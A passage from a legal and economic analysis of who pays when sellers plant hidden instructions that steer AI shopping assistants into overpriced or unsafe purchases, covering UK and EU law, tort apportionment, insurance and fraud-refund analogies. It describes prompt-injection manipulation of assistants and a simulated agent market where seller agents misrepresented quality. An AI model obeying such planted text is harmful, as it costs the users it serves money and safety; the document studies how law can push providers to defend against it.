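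After several weeks of talks with the CMA, Meta changed Muse's terms to make them fairer. Radar Digital points out in *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026) that the CMA didn't say which clauses had changed. Politico compared the British and US terms, and Bambridge (2026) reports in *Meta’s UK rollout for its Muse AI agent* that Meta will be liable for more of Muse's mistakes in Britain. Meta could presumably have offered Americans the same terms, so the difference suggests that regulation led it to accept more of the risk in Britain.

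The FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) the same day. A company whose agent starts payments or arranges credit may need the FCA's authorisation, even if it calls itself a technology provider. Stan (2026) reports in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that some products will need authorisation at launch and others will come to need it later. Albu (2026) explains in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the FCA has asked banks to consider whether to accept payments ordered by an agent at all, and what liabilities they would take on by doing so.

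Authorisation could matter a great deal to someone who has lost £60, because customers of authorised firms can generally complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for consumers and can order compensation. But its remit covers regulated activities such as making a payment. A provider could argue that its payment service worked properly and that the complaint is about the choice of heater.

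### Clear terms and fair terms

Neither the March guidance nor the Muse statement settles who repays a user when an outside seller has tricked the assistant. A provider could satisfy the CMA's point about surprises by stating prominently that users bear this risk, but the term would still have to be fair. CMS considers a blanket exclusion of the provider's liability unenforceable under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, but a narrower exclusion is harder to judge. A term that excludes losses from sellers' tricks "that we could not reasonably have prevented" might be enforceable. If it also covered orders above the user's price limit, it probably wouldn't be, because a price check would prevent most of them.

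The CMA could also accept that a provider acted on the risk and was still deceived, even though the user would lose just as much money. The statement requires suppliers to put customers' security and interests at the heart of the design, and a provider with a price check, a filter and a record of regular testing could argue that it had done so.

### Europe's unfair practices rules

The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans much the same conduct as the British Act. Two rulings by the EU Court of Justice make the directive stricter than US negligence law towards an honest intermediary.

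In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), an Austrian travel agency had told customers that certain hotels were available only through it. The hotels had promised this in their contracts, then broke the promise without the agency's knowledge. The court held that a misleading claim is unfair even if the business took proper care. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a cable company gave one customer the wrong end date for a contract, which cost the customer about €18. The court held that this could be a misleading practice even though it was an isolated mistake and the customer could have found the right date elsewhere.

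These rulings cover much of the heater case. A provider that passes on a seller's lie resembles the travel agency, and one wrong answer to one user can be enough to break the rules. The provider's good faith would matter more in a claim based on professional diligence. The user or regulator would then have to show that the provider lacked a safeguard that a competent provider would have had. A diligence claim is the better approach when the assistant bought the heater without telling the user anything false.

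The directive also covers ranking. A business that lets consumers search offers from different sellers generally has to disclose the main factors behind the order of the results. Showing search results without clearly disclosing that a seller paid for a higher position is always unfair, with no need to prove that it influenced anyone. The rule applies whatever technology presents the results, so it should cover an assistant that names one paid product in a chat. It doesn't cover the assistant's provider in the heater case, which took no money from the seller and didn't know that planted text was among the factors behind the recommendation. The EU's exemption for hosting services is unlikely to protect the provider, because the assistant wrote the recommendation itself.

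National authorities enforce the directive. When they act together against an infringement across several countries, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's turnover in those countries, compared with a British maximum of 10% of worldwide turnover.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

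The ban covers AI systems that manipulate people, whereas in the heater case a person manipulated the AI system. The seller doesn't supply or operate the user's assistant, so the ban probably doesn't apply to the seller. If the assistant bought the heater on its own, it didn't distort a decision by the user. A €60 loss is also unlikely to count as significant harm, although the fire in version C could.

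The provider could also rely on the Act's explanatory text, under which a company may not have intended to distort behaviour if the cause lay outside the system and beyond the company's control. But this covers only factors the company couldn't reasonably foresee, and planted instructions are now easy to foresee. The ban also covers systems that distort behaviour without having that objective. A regulator could therefore argue that a provider who knowingly left an assistant open to such attacks had put a deceptive system on the market. That argument would require a very broad reading of "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", because the seller, not the provider, used the technique.

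Another part of the Act is much more relevant to attacks by outsiders, but it applies only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It requires these systems to resist attempts to alter their behaviour, including through inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes. Ordinary shopping assistants aren't on the high-risk list.

### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to update consumer law for online services. In its 2024 review of the existing rules, the Commission estimated that harmful online practices cost EU consumers at least €7.9 billion a year. The planned law is mainly about manipulative interface design, addictive features, unfair personalisation, influencer marketing and subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

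The Commission scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text, and companies would probably get time to adapt, so the law can't help anyone who buys a heater this winter. It could fill the gap in the AI Act by banning sellers from manipulating consumers' assistants. The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and legal scholars, has proposed that EU law protect automated decision-making tools from manipulation.

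In the meantime, national regulators have to work with the laws they already enforce. On 4 December, Ireland's Data Protection Commission published its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), which announced talks with several global technology companies about their agents. The talks concern personal data, so they are relevant to what an assistant remembers about a user but not to who repays the user for a harmful purchase.

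### Getting back the overpayment

Tort law and the EU's new product liability rules do little for the buyer in version A, who has overpaid by £60 or €60. But British and European buyers can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days of delivery, without giving a reason or proving that the seller tricked the assistant. The buyer returns the heater, usually paying the postage, and gets the full price back. Since June 2026, EU rules have also required online sellers to offer a clearly labelled function for cancelling.

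CMS expects returns to solve most problems with purchases by AI agents. But the buyer has to notice the overpayment in time, which is less likely if they used an assistant to avoid thinking about the purchase. A retailer can reduce the refund if the buyer has used the heater beyond trying it out. And a seller that plants hidden instructions may not honour the right to cancel.

A British buyer who wants to keep the heater may be able to claim a discount from a seller who misled them. Under rules that the 2024 Act left in place for now, the discount is 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the price, depending on how serious the conduct was. On a £140 heater, the two lowest levels give £35 and £70, compared with a loss of £60. The misleading conduct must have been a significant factor in the consumer's decision to buy, so this remedy is weaker if the assistant decided alone. It is also unavailable against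 an honest retailer whose listing someone else altered. Section 75, which can make a credit card company liable for the seller's wrongdoing, is little help when the heater matches its description.

In Britain, the user's best claim against the provider is probably for breach of contract. Under the Consumer Rights Act, a business that supplies a service to a consumer must use reasonable care and skill, and its terms can't exclude that duty. Contract damages can cover purely financial loss, so the user avoids the main obstacle to a negligence claim. A missing price check is good evidence of poor care, and the damages would be the £60. The provider's statements about its service can also become part of the contract if the user relied on them. A provider that promised never to exceed a user's budget would then owe the £60 even if it had been careful. If the assistant only recommended the heater,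 though, the provider can reply that the user saw the price and accepted it.

EU law supports a similar claim. A 2019 directive requires digital services to match their contract and to perform as consumers can reasonably expect, including on security. It generally applies even when the user provides personal data instead of paying money, and it leaves damages to national law. Since 2022, member states have also had to give consumers harmed by unfair commercial practices access to compensation, but each country sets the conditions. German law, for example, requires the business to have acted intentionally or negligently, so whether it took care matters for compensation there, even though the EU Court left care out when deciding whether a practice is unfair.

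Few people would sue over €60 under any of these rules. EU law therefore allows approved consumer organisations to seek compensation for many people in one case. In Britain the CMA could order compensation itself, but only if it could show that the provider, not just the vanished seller, had broken the law.

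## Which liability rule gives providers reason to resist manipulation?

A provider that expects to pay for losses from harmful purchases has a reason to prevent those purchases. The strength of that incentive depends partly on how courts divide a loss, because several parties may be at fault and some of them can't pay.

### Dividing $40,000

In version C, the fire does $40,000 of damage to the user's home, and the seller is insolvent. Suppose a jury finds the seller 70% at fault, the provider 25% and the user 5%, perhaps for leaving the heater too close to a curtain.

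Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the provider owes $10,000. Under joint and several liability, the user, who is 5% at fault, can collect the other 95% of the loss from any defendant at fault, so the provider owes $38,000. Some states instead divide the insolvent party's share among the others in proportion to their fault, so the provider and the user would split the whole loss 25 to 5.

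| Rule | Provider pays | User bears |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Seller's share divided in proportion to fault | $33,333 | $6,667 |
| Joint and several liability | $38,000 | $2,000 |

Every US state once used joint and several liability. According to the law firm Kennedys, the reasoning was that leaving an innocent person uncompensated is worse than overburdening a defendant who was slightly at fault. Mendelson's *Tort Reform* describes how Arizona abolished the rule for most cases in 1987. Kennedys counts 15 jurisdictions that keep the rule in its pure form, while most states have modified it. A common modification applies it only to a defendant with more than half of the fault, so this provider would pay $10,000.

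The user may have a way around such limits. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a business that carelessly fails to protect someone from a specific intentional wrong must also pay the wrongdoer's share. Filtering listings is meant to protect users from dishonest sellers, so the heater's buyer could cite this principle, although states don't have to follow it.

Juries may also give the user a larger share of the fault when AI is involved. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to divide fault in invented cases about generative AI. About 36% put some of the fault on the AI system. The researchers then told participants that software can't legally be at fault and asked them again. In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, some of its share moved to the victim or the person using the AI instead of the company that deployed it.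 Part of this is arithmetic, since removing one party raises everyone else's percentage. But in 27% of the answers, the victim's or user's share rose by more than this effect would explain.

The jury could blame the heater's buyer both as the victim and as the AI's user. If it moved ten more points of fault from the provider to the buyer, the provider would owe $6,000 under several liability and $34,000 under joint and several liability. Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care, partly to protect victims from this effect. Participants who learned about the rule rarely adjusted their findings to produce a particular payment, though critics might fear that jurors would.

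### Provider and model developer

A defendant that has paid more than its share can usually seek contribution, meaning partial repayment from others at fault. Indemnity moves the entire loss to someone else, often because a contract requires it. According to CLM, a US association for people who handle insurance claims and lawsuits, most states allow contribution.

Suppose a start-up built the shopping app on a rented model, and the jury divides the provider's 25% into 15% for the start-up and 10% for the model developer. The user collects the full $38,000 from the start-up. If contribution is proportional to fault, the developer owes the start-up $15,200. FindLaw notes that some contribution rules use equal shares instead, so the developer would owe $19,000. If the developer had agreed to indemnify the start-up, it would owe all $38,000.

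In practice, the contract may matter more than the jury's percentages. Nguyen and colleagues expect companies to negotiate how to share such losses, before or after the harm. But a small start-up may have little bargaining power, and the developer's standard terms could make it indemnify the developer. Without a clear contract, the two companies would have to argue about what caused the harm, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that AI harms are hard to trace to particular design choices.

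Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses a mathematical model to study one developer that rents its AI model to several competing companies. Competition generally leads those companies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The developer may invest too little, because it can't recover the full value of a safer model through its fees. Making the developer liable for accidents gives similar results, presumably because the two sides adjust the fee. Whether the user is compensated may therefore matter more than which of them pays. But the analysis covers safety that improves with more training data, whereas a start-up that leaves out a price check has a simpler problem that only it can fix.

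### A defence worth buying

Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) set out the aim behind much of the economics of tort law, which is to minimise the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. Calabresi wanted losses to fall on whoever could avoid them most cheaply. Steven Shavell later worked out mathematically how different liability rules affect the care people take. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Shavell's analysis to AI, and warns that when several parties could each reduce the harm, any party that never pays for it will tend to do too little to prevent it.

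The seller could prevent the harm most easily, by not planting the text, but is often beyond legal reach. For the remaining parties, *Delegation Rights* (2026) would hold an agent's provider responsible for actions outside the user's permission, and the user responsible for knowingly overriding a required warning. Under that rule, the provider would be liable for an unapproved $140 order.

The following example shows when a provider would pay for a defence. An assistant makes 1,000,000 purchases a year. Sellers manipulate 0.5% of them, and each manipulated purchase costs the user $60, so users lose $300,000 a year on 5,000 purchases. A defence that costs $150,000 a year would prevent 80% of these manipulated purchases and save users $240,000. By Judge Hand's formula, the defence is worth buying because it costs 15 cents per purchase the assistant makes and saves users 24 cents.

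The result depends on these invented figures. If the rate were one in 10,000, as in the earlier negligence example, the losses would total only $6,000 and the same defence would not be worth its cost.

The table shows what the provider pays if every victim claims. US tort law mostly bars claims for such financial losses, so the bottom two rows assume a statute that allows them.

| Rule | Provider's cost without the defence | Provider's cost with it | Does it buy the defence? |
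|---|---|---|---|
| Users bear their losses | $0 | $150,000 | No |
| Provider is immune | $0 | $150,000 | No |
| Negligence | $300,000 | $150,000 | Yes |
| Strict liability | $300,000 | $210,000 | Yes |

If users bear the losses or the provider is immune, the defence against manipulation only adds to the provider's costs. A provider might still buy it to attract customers, but users can't easily see which assistant resists manipulation, and an average loss of 30 cents per purchase is too small for most people to notice.

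Under negligence, a provider without the defence has been careless. Each victim can show an 80% chance that the defence would have prevented the purchase, which meets the usual standard of proof, so all 5,000 victims can win. A provider with the defence has taken reasonable care and owes nothing for the 1,000 bad purchases that remain. Under strict liability, that provider would have to pay for those purchases, which adds $60,000 to its costs.

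That extra $60,000 gives the provider a reason to keep improving its defences. Suppose a second defence costs $40,000 and would stop three quarters of the remaining losses, saving $45,000. A strictly liable provider would buy it, but a provider facing negligence claims would do so only if it expected a court to know about the defence and require it. Strict liability also makes a provider think harder about whether its assistant should buy from unknown sellers at all. In the US, however, design defect claims may not have these effects. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes that the supposedly strict rules on design have drifted towards a negligence standard.

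The way courts divide the loss can reverse the result for negligence. If the provider owes only 25% of each loss, it expects to pay $75,000 without the defence, so it won't spend $150,000 on the defence. If it owes 95% because the seller can't pay, it expects to pay $285,000 without the defence, so it buys it.

### When only one victim in ten claims

Few people will pursue a $60 loss, so suppose only one victim in ten files a claim. A provider without the defence then pays $30,000 under either tort rule. With the defence, it pays $150,000 under negligence and $156,000 under strict liability. The provider therefore saves money by leaving the defence out, although users still lose $300,000 a year.

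In this example, a provider facing negligence liability breaks even on its defence against manipulation only if at least half of the victims claim, and a strictly liable provider only if at least 62.5% do. So the share of victims who claim matters more than the choice between negligence and strict liability.

A penalty could make up for the missing claims. If each successful victim receives ten times the loss, or $600, the provider again expects to pay $300,000 without the defence, so it buys the defence. Triple damages, which some consumer statutes allow, would raise the expected payment to only $90,000. But a large penalty also encourages people to claim. If half of the victims claimed $600 each, a strictly liable provider would owe $300,000 even with the defence, five times the remaining harm. It might then make its assistant far too cautious or stop offering purchases.

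A collective action avoids that problem because it can recover each victim's actual loss. One case on behalf of all 5,000 victims would bring the provider's bill back to $300,000. A regulator that can order refunds, as the British one can, would have the same effect. In the US, many terms of service bar class actions, which may weaken a provider's incentives more than a disclaimer does.

### Insurance, profits and deposits

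Liability gives little incentive to a company that can't pay damages. A start-up with $100,000 in assets can't lose more than that, so it has no financial reason to buy a $150,000 defence against manipulation, even if every victim would file a claim. *Delegation Rights* suggests that high-risk providers may need insurance or a bond (money set aside for claims) before they can operate.

Insurance can also restore the incentive if premiums reflect risk. If every victim claims under strict liability, an insurer would expect to pay $300,000 without the defence and $60,000 with it, so it could cut the premium by up to $240,000 for a provider that installed it. A flat premium would remove the incentive. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) points out that insurers can regulate AI companies only as far as liability reaches. If just one victim in ten claims, the insurer saves only $24,000,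 and no sensible discount would cover the cost of the defence.

Disgorgement makes a company give up what it gained from wrongdoing, whatever its victims lost. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) discusses it alongside product liability as a way to encourage safer design. The amount taken doesn't depend on how many victims claim, but it does depend on what counts as the gain. At the 3% commission in the earlier example, the more expensive heater earns the provider an extra $1.80 per sale, or $9,000 over 5,000 purchases. Losing $9,000 wouldn't justify spending $150,000 on the defence. If a court also took the $150,000 that the provider saved by leaving the defence out, the provider would no longer come out ahead, but a court might be reluctant to treat a saved expense as profit.

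Sellers could also put up money in advance. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which GPT-4o agents bought and sold goods. Sellers knew the quality of their products, but buyers learned it only after paying. When ratings were the only check on sellers, they misrepresented quality. In another version, sellers could back a claim with a deposit, which they lost if a buyer successfully challenged the claim. This reduced deception and left the market as a whole better off.

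A deposit works even if the seller later disappears, because the seller has already put up the money. Suppose a seller of worthless heaters makes $120 on each sale. If every buyer challenges, forfeiting a $150 deposit on each sale turns that profit into a $30 loss. But if only one buyer in ten challenges, the expected penalty is $15 per sale and the fraud is still profitable. A deposit also does nothing about a hidden command to choose the heater, because the command contains no claim for a buyer to challenge.

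### What each rule rewards

Of the provider's options, only the defence in the example makes the assistant more robust, but under each rule the provider also has cheaper ways to reduce what it owes.

| Rule | The provider's cheapest response |
|---|---|
| Users bear their losses | Write a clear disclaimer |
| Immunity for other people's content | Pass on sellers' words and add little |
| Liability that depends on knowledge | Avoid finding out about attacks |
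| Negligence | Adopt precautions that courts recognise, and keep records of them |
| Strict liability | Stop losses by any means, including by dropping unfamiliar sellers |
| Deception law | Promise less |
| Duty of loyalty | Give up commissions and side deals |

A negligence rule may encourage providers to add constant confirmation prompts, because courts can easily see them and they cost the provider almost nothing. Suppose the assistant asks for approval before every purchase. Most people approve without checking, so the prompts stop only one manipulated purchase in five. That saves users $60,000 but takes up time worth about $56,000, at the earlier estimate of 5.6 cents per approval. If courts treat an approved order as the user's own choice, users bear the other $240,000 in losses, and the provider has avoided buying the $150,000 defence. Courts could discourage this by giving providers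 credit only for prompts that tell users something useful, such as that an order is $60 over their limit.

Negligence gives providers more reason to build assistants that actually resist manipulation when courts closely examine how the attack worked. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that a developer with weak safeguards shouldn't escape liability by blaming a user who tricked its model, and that this defence should apply only to sophisticated tricks. If courts applied the same idea to text planted by sellers, a provider could blame the seller only when the attack would have beaten a well-protected assistant.

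Strict liability comes closest to rewarding robustness itself, because the provider pays for every remaining loss, however good its records look. Its main side effect is harm to honest sellers. When Yu and colleagues tested their filter at a more aggressive setting, it caught more attacks, including 95.8% of those that used a step-by-step argument, but it wrongly flagged 2.5% of honest texts, about twice as many as before. On a marketplace with a million honest listings, that would demote about 13,000 more. A strictly liable provider has reason to choose the aggressive setting, because it pays for each attack it misses while honest sellers bear most of the cost of false alarms. It could go further and recommend only large retailers. A right for sellers to see why the filter demoted them, and to appeal, would limit the damage.

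Liability rules that depend on what a provider knows can discourage testing. For instance, the EU's hosting exemption ends once a service knows about illegal content, so a provider that relied on it might prefer not to look for planted text. Strict liability removes the advantage of not looking, because the provider owes the same damages whether or not it knew about the text. Negligence removes most of that advantage if courts treat a failure to test as careless.

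Deception law and a duty of loyalty give the provider less reason to resist manipulation in the heater case. A provider can comply with deception law by promising less, and can meet a duty of loyalty by keeping its assistant free of conflicts of interest, even though that assistant can still follow a hidden command. A loyalty bill therefore also needs a duty of care to cover manipulation by outsiders.

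### Lapses that nobody detects

AI researchers call a system aligned if it pursues the goals its users or developers intend. An aligned shopping assistant would pursue the user's interests even when no one could detect a lapse. Liability doesn't directly reward this, because a court can act only on a lapse that someone has found.

Suppose the provider adds a price check and the manipulator responds by charging $79. The planted text still gets the assistant to buy that heater, although an equally good one costs $65. The user has lost $14, but the receipt shows an order within the limit and nobody complains. A larger penalty can't solve this. It would have to be a thousand times the loss if one victim in a thousand noticed, and no amount would be enough if none did.

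A provider that responds only to claims will therefore fix only the failures that produce claims. If it also trains its model on those failures alone, the model may learn to stay under the limit without getting better at finding a good heater. To find the other failures, the provider has to look for cases where the user had no reason to complain.

A liability rule could give providers reason to resist manipulation by exposing lapses that would otherwise stay hidden. An auditor could rerun a random sample of purchases with and without suspicious text, as Caville and colleagues did with travel searches. In the example, 10,000 sampled purchases would include about 50 manipulated ones, enough for a reasonable estimate of the total. The provider could then pay based on the estimated loss, regardless of how many users filed claims. The auditor would need the provider's records and would miss any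 manipulation that the reruns couldn't reproduce. A duty of loyalty would help by making the $14 loss a legal wrong, but someone would still have to detect the loss.

### Evidence from payment fraud

Banks face a similar problem, because criminals trick their customers and then disappear. In the US, the $50 limit on a cardholder's liability leaves banks and merchants with nearly all the cost of unauthorized credit card charges. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) compares how countries treated disputed cash-machine withdrawals. US banks had to prove that the customer was wrong, while customers in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands had to prove that the bank was. Anderson reported that US banks suffered less fraud even though they spent less on security, because they spent the money more effectively. That fits the theory, but a comparison of a few countries can't rule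 out other explanations.

In October 2015, the US card networks moved the cost of counterfeit-card fraud in shops to whichever of the shop or the card's issuer had not adopted chip technology. Many shops then installed chip readers, and Visa reported that counterfeit fraud fell by more than three quarters at those shops. Criminals shifted to online purchases, where a chip doesn't help.

Those rules mostly concern payments the customer never made. Britain has tested a rule closer to the heater case. It covers people who were deceived into authorising a payment, which the industry calls authorised push payment fraud. Since October 2024, banks have had to refund most victims, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. They can refuse a customer who was too careless, and can deduct up to £100 from each claim. The maximum refund is £85,000. Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing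 fraud* reports that the regulator had planned a limit of £415,000 but lowered it after parts of the banking industry objected.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, estimates that these scams cost about 21% less in the first year of the rule than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The differences between banks are more persuasive than the total. Before the rule, banks that received stolen money generally paid nothing. Under the rule, the five banks with the highest rates of incoming fraud reduced those rates by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest reduced theirs by no more than 23%. In interviews, banks said the rule had led them to act or to act sooner.

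But very high rates often fall on their own, and the rule applied to every bank at once, so there was no comparison group. Banks had also begun preparing before the rule took effect.

From October 2023, the regulator also published figures on how much fraud the largest banks had and how often they refunded victims. Frontier Economics found little evidence that publishing them directly changed banks' fraud prevention, or that customers left the worst performers. This is evidence against the idea that users will discipline careless AI providers by switching to better ones.

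The rule's net benefit is modest. Banks spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, leaving a net gain of £17 million to £29 million. Some criminals also appear to have moved to international payments, which the rule doesn't cover. If the rule caused all of the growth in international scams, and scams that victims report late fell at the same rate as the others, the net result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still expects a net gain, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule.

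More recently, however, losses from authorised push payment fraud rose 22% to £316 million in the first half of 2026, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). These figures include payments the refund rule doesn't cover, and they count cases when the bank closes them, so some of the scams may have happened before 2026. But late reports probably can't explain the whole increase, because purchase scams, which people tend to notice fairly quickly, made up about 69% of the cases. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) describes the number of claims under the rule as steady, so fraud may be growing mainly among payments the rule doesn't cover.

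The banks argue that the rule targets the wrong companies. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) accepts that refunds help victims but calls for tougher duties on online platforms, where 58% of the cases in the first half of 2026 began. UK Finance represents banks, which would gain from sharing the cost, but its argument is still persuasive for AI assistants, because a marketplace that hosts the planted text has little reason to remove it if only the assistant's provider pays.

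Britain's rule wouldn't refund the heater's buyer in version A. It excludes card payments and ordinary disputes about goods, and the £100 deduction could reduce the refund on a £60 loss to zero. A similar rule for assistants would work best for orders above the user's recorded limit. The log contains both the limit and the price, so the provider could refund the difference automatically. In the example, every victim would then receive a refund, which would bring the provider's expected bill close to $300,000. These refunds wouldn't help a user who bought the heater on the assistant's recommendation.

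### Prices, innovation and careless users

Providers would probably pass some of their costs on to users. Under strict liability, the defence and the remaining refunds cost 21 cents per purchase, which is less than the 30 cents that users lose on average without them. So even if users pay the whole cost, they are 9 cents better off on average. But someone who checks every purchase would pay the 21 cents for protection they hardly need.

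The cost of handling claims could also cancel out the benefit. The defence saves $90,000 overall but leaves 1,000 manipulated purchases, so if each claim costs more than $90 to process, the total exceeds the saving. A lawsuit costs far more than that, which is another reason to prefer automatic refunds for small losses.

The concern about innovation is harder to test. Yao warns that very unpredictable liability could discourage new products or drive companies to places with weaker rules. In Tsoy's model, requiring a minimum level of safety leads companies to invest more in it, but strict requirements reduce their profits and might slow adoption or push a developer out of the market. The Payment Systems Regulator reports no evidence that the British rule drove any firm out of the market. But its costs were a heavier burden for small and growing firms, and at one firm the increase in refunds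 equalled 2.6% of revenue. The rule also seems to have created some business. The founder of a fraud-prevention company told Frontier Economics that pitches to investors now mention banks' liability. An AI start-up may be less able than a bank to absorb a sudden cost, so a fixed cap per purchase would make its liability easier to insure.

Guaranteed refunds might also make an assistant's users careless, so that they stop setting price limits or approve orders without reading them. In Britain, banks rejected only about 3% of scam claims by value for carelessness, and the regulator's survey, reported in FF News' *International Fraud Awareness Week*, found that victims who got their money back felt more vigilant afterwards. But banks told Frontier Economics that the carelessness exception was difficult to use, so the low rejection rate is weak evidence of how careful customers were. Only 24%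 of consumers knew about the refund rule in January 2025, so it couldn't have made most people careless. Only about half of scam victims asked for their money back.

The risk would be greater for an assistant that advertised its refunds. A small deduction from each refund would give users a reason to pay attention, but it would have to be much smaller than Britain's £100, which would wipe out a $60 claim. Reducing refunds only when users knowingly approved an order above their limit would target carelessness more precisely and wouldn't penalise someone who never saw the price.
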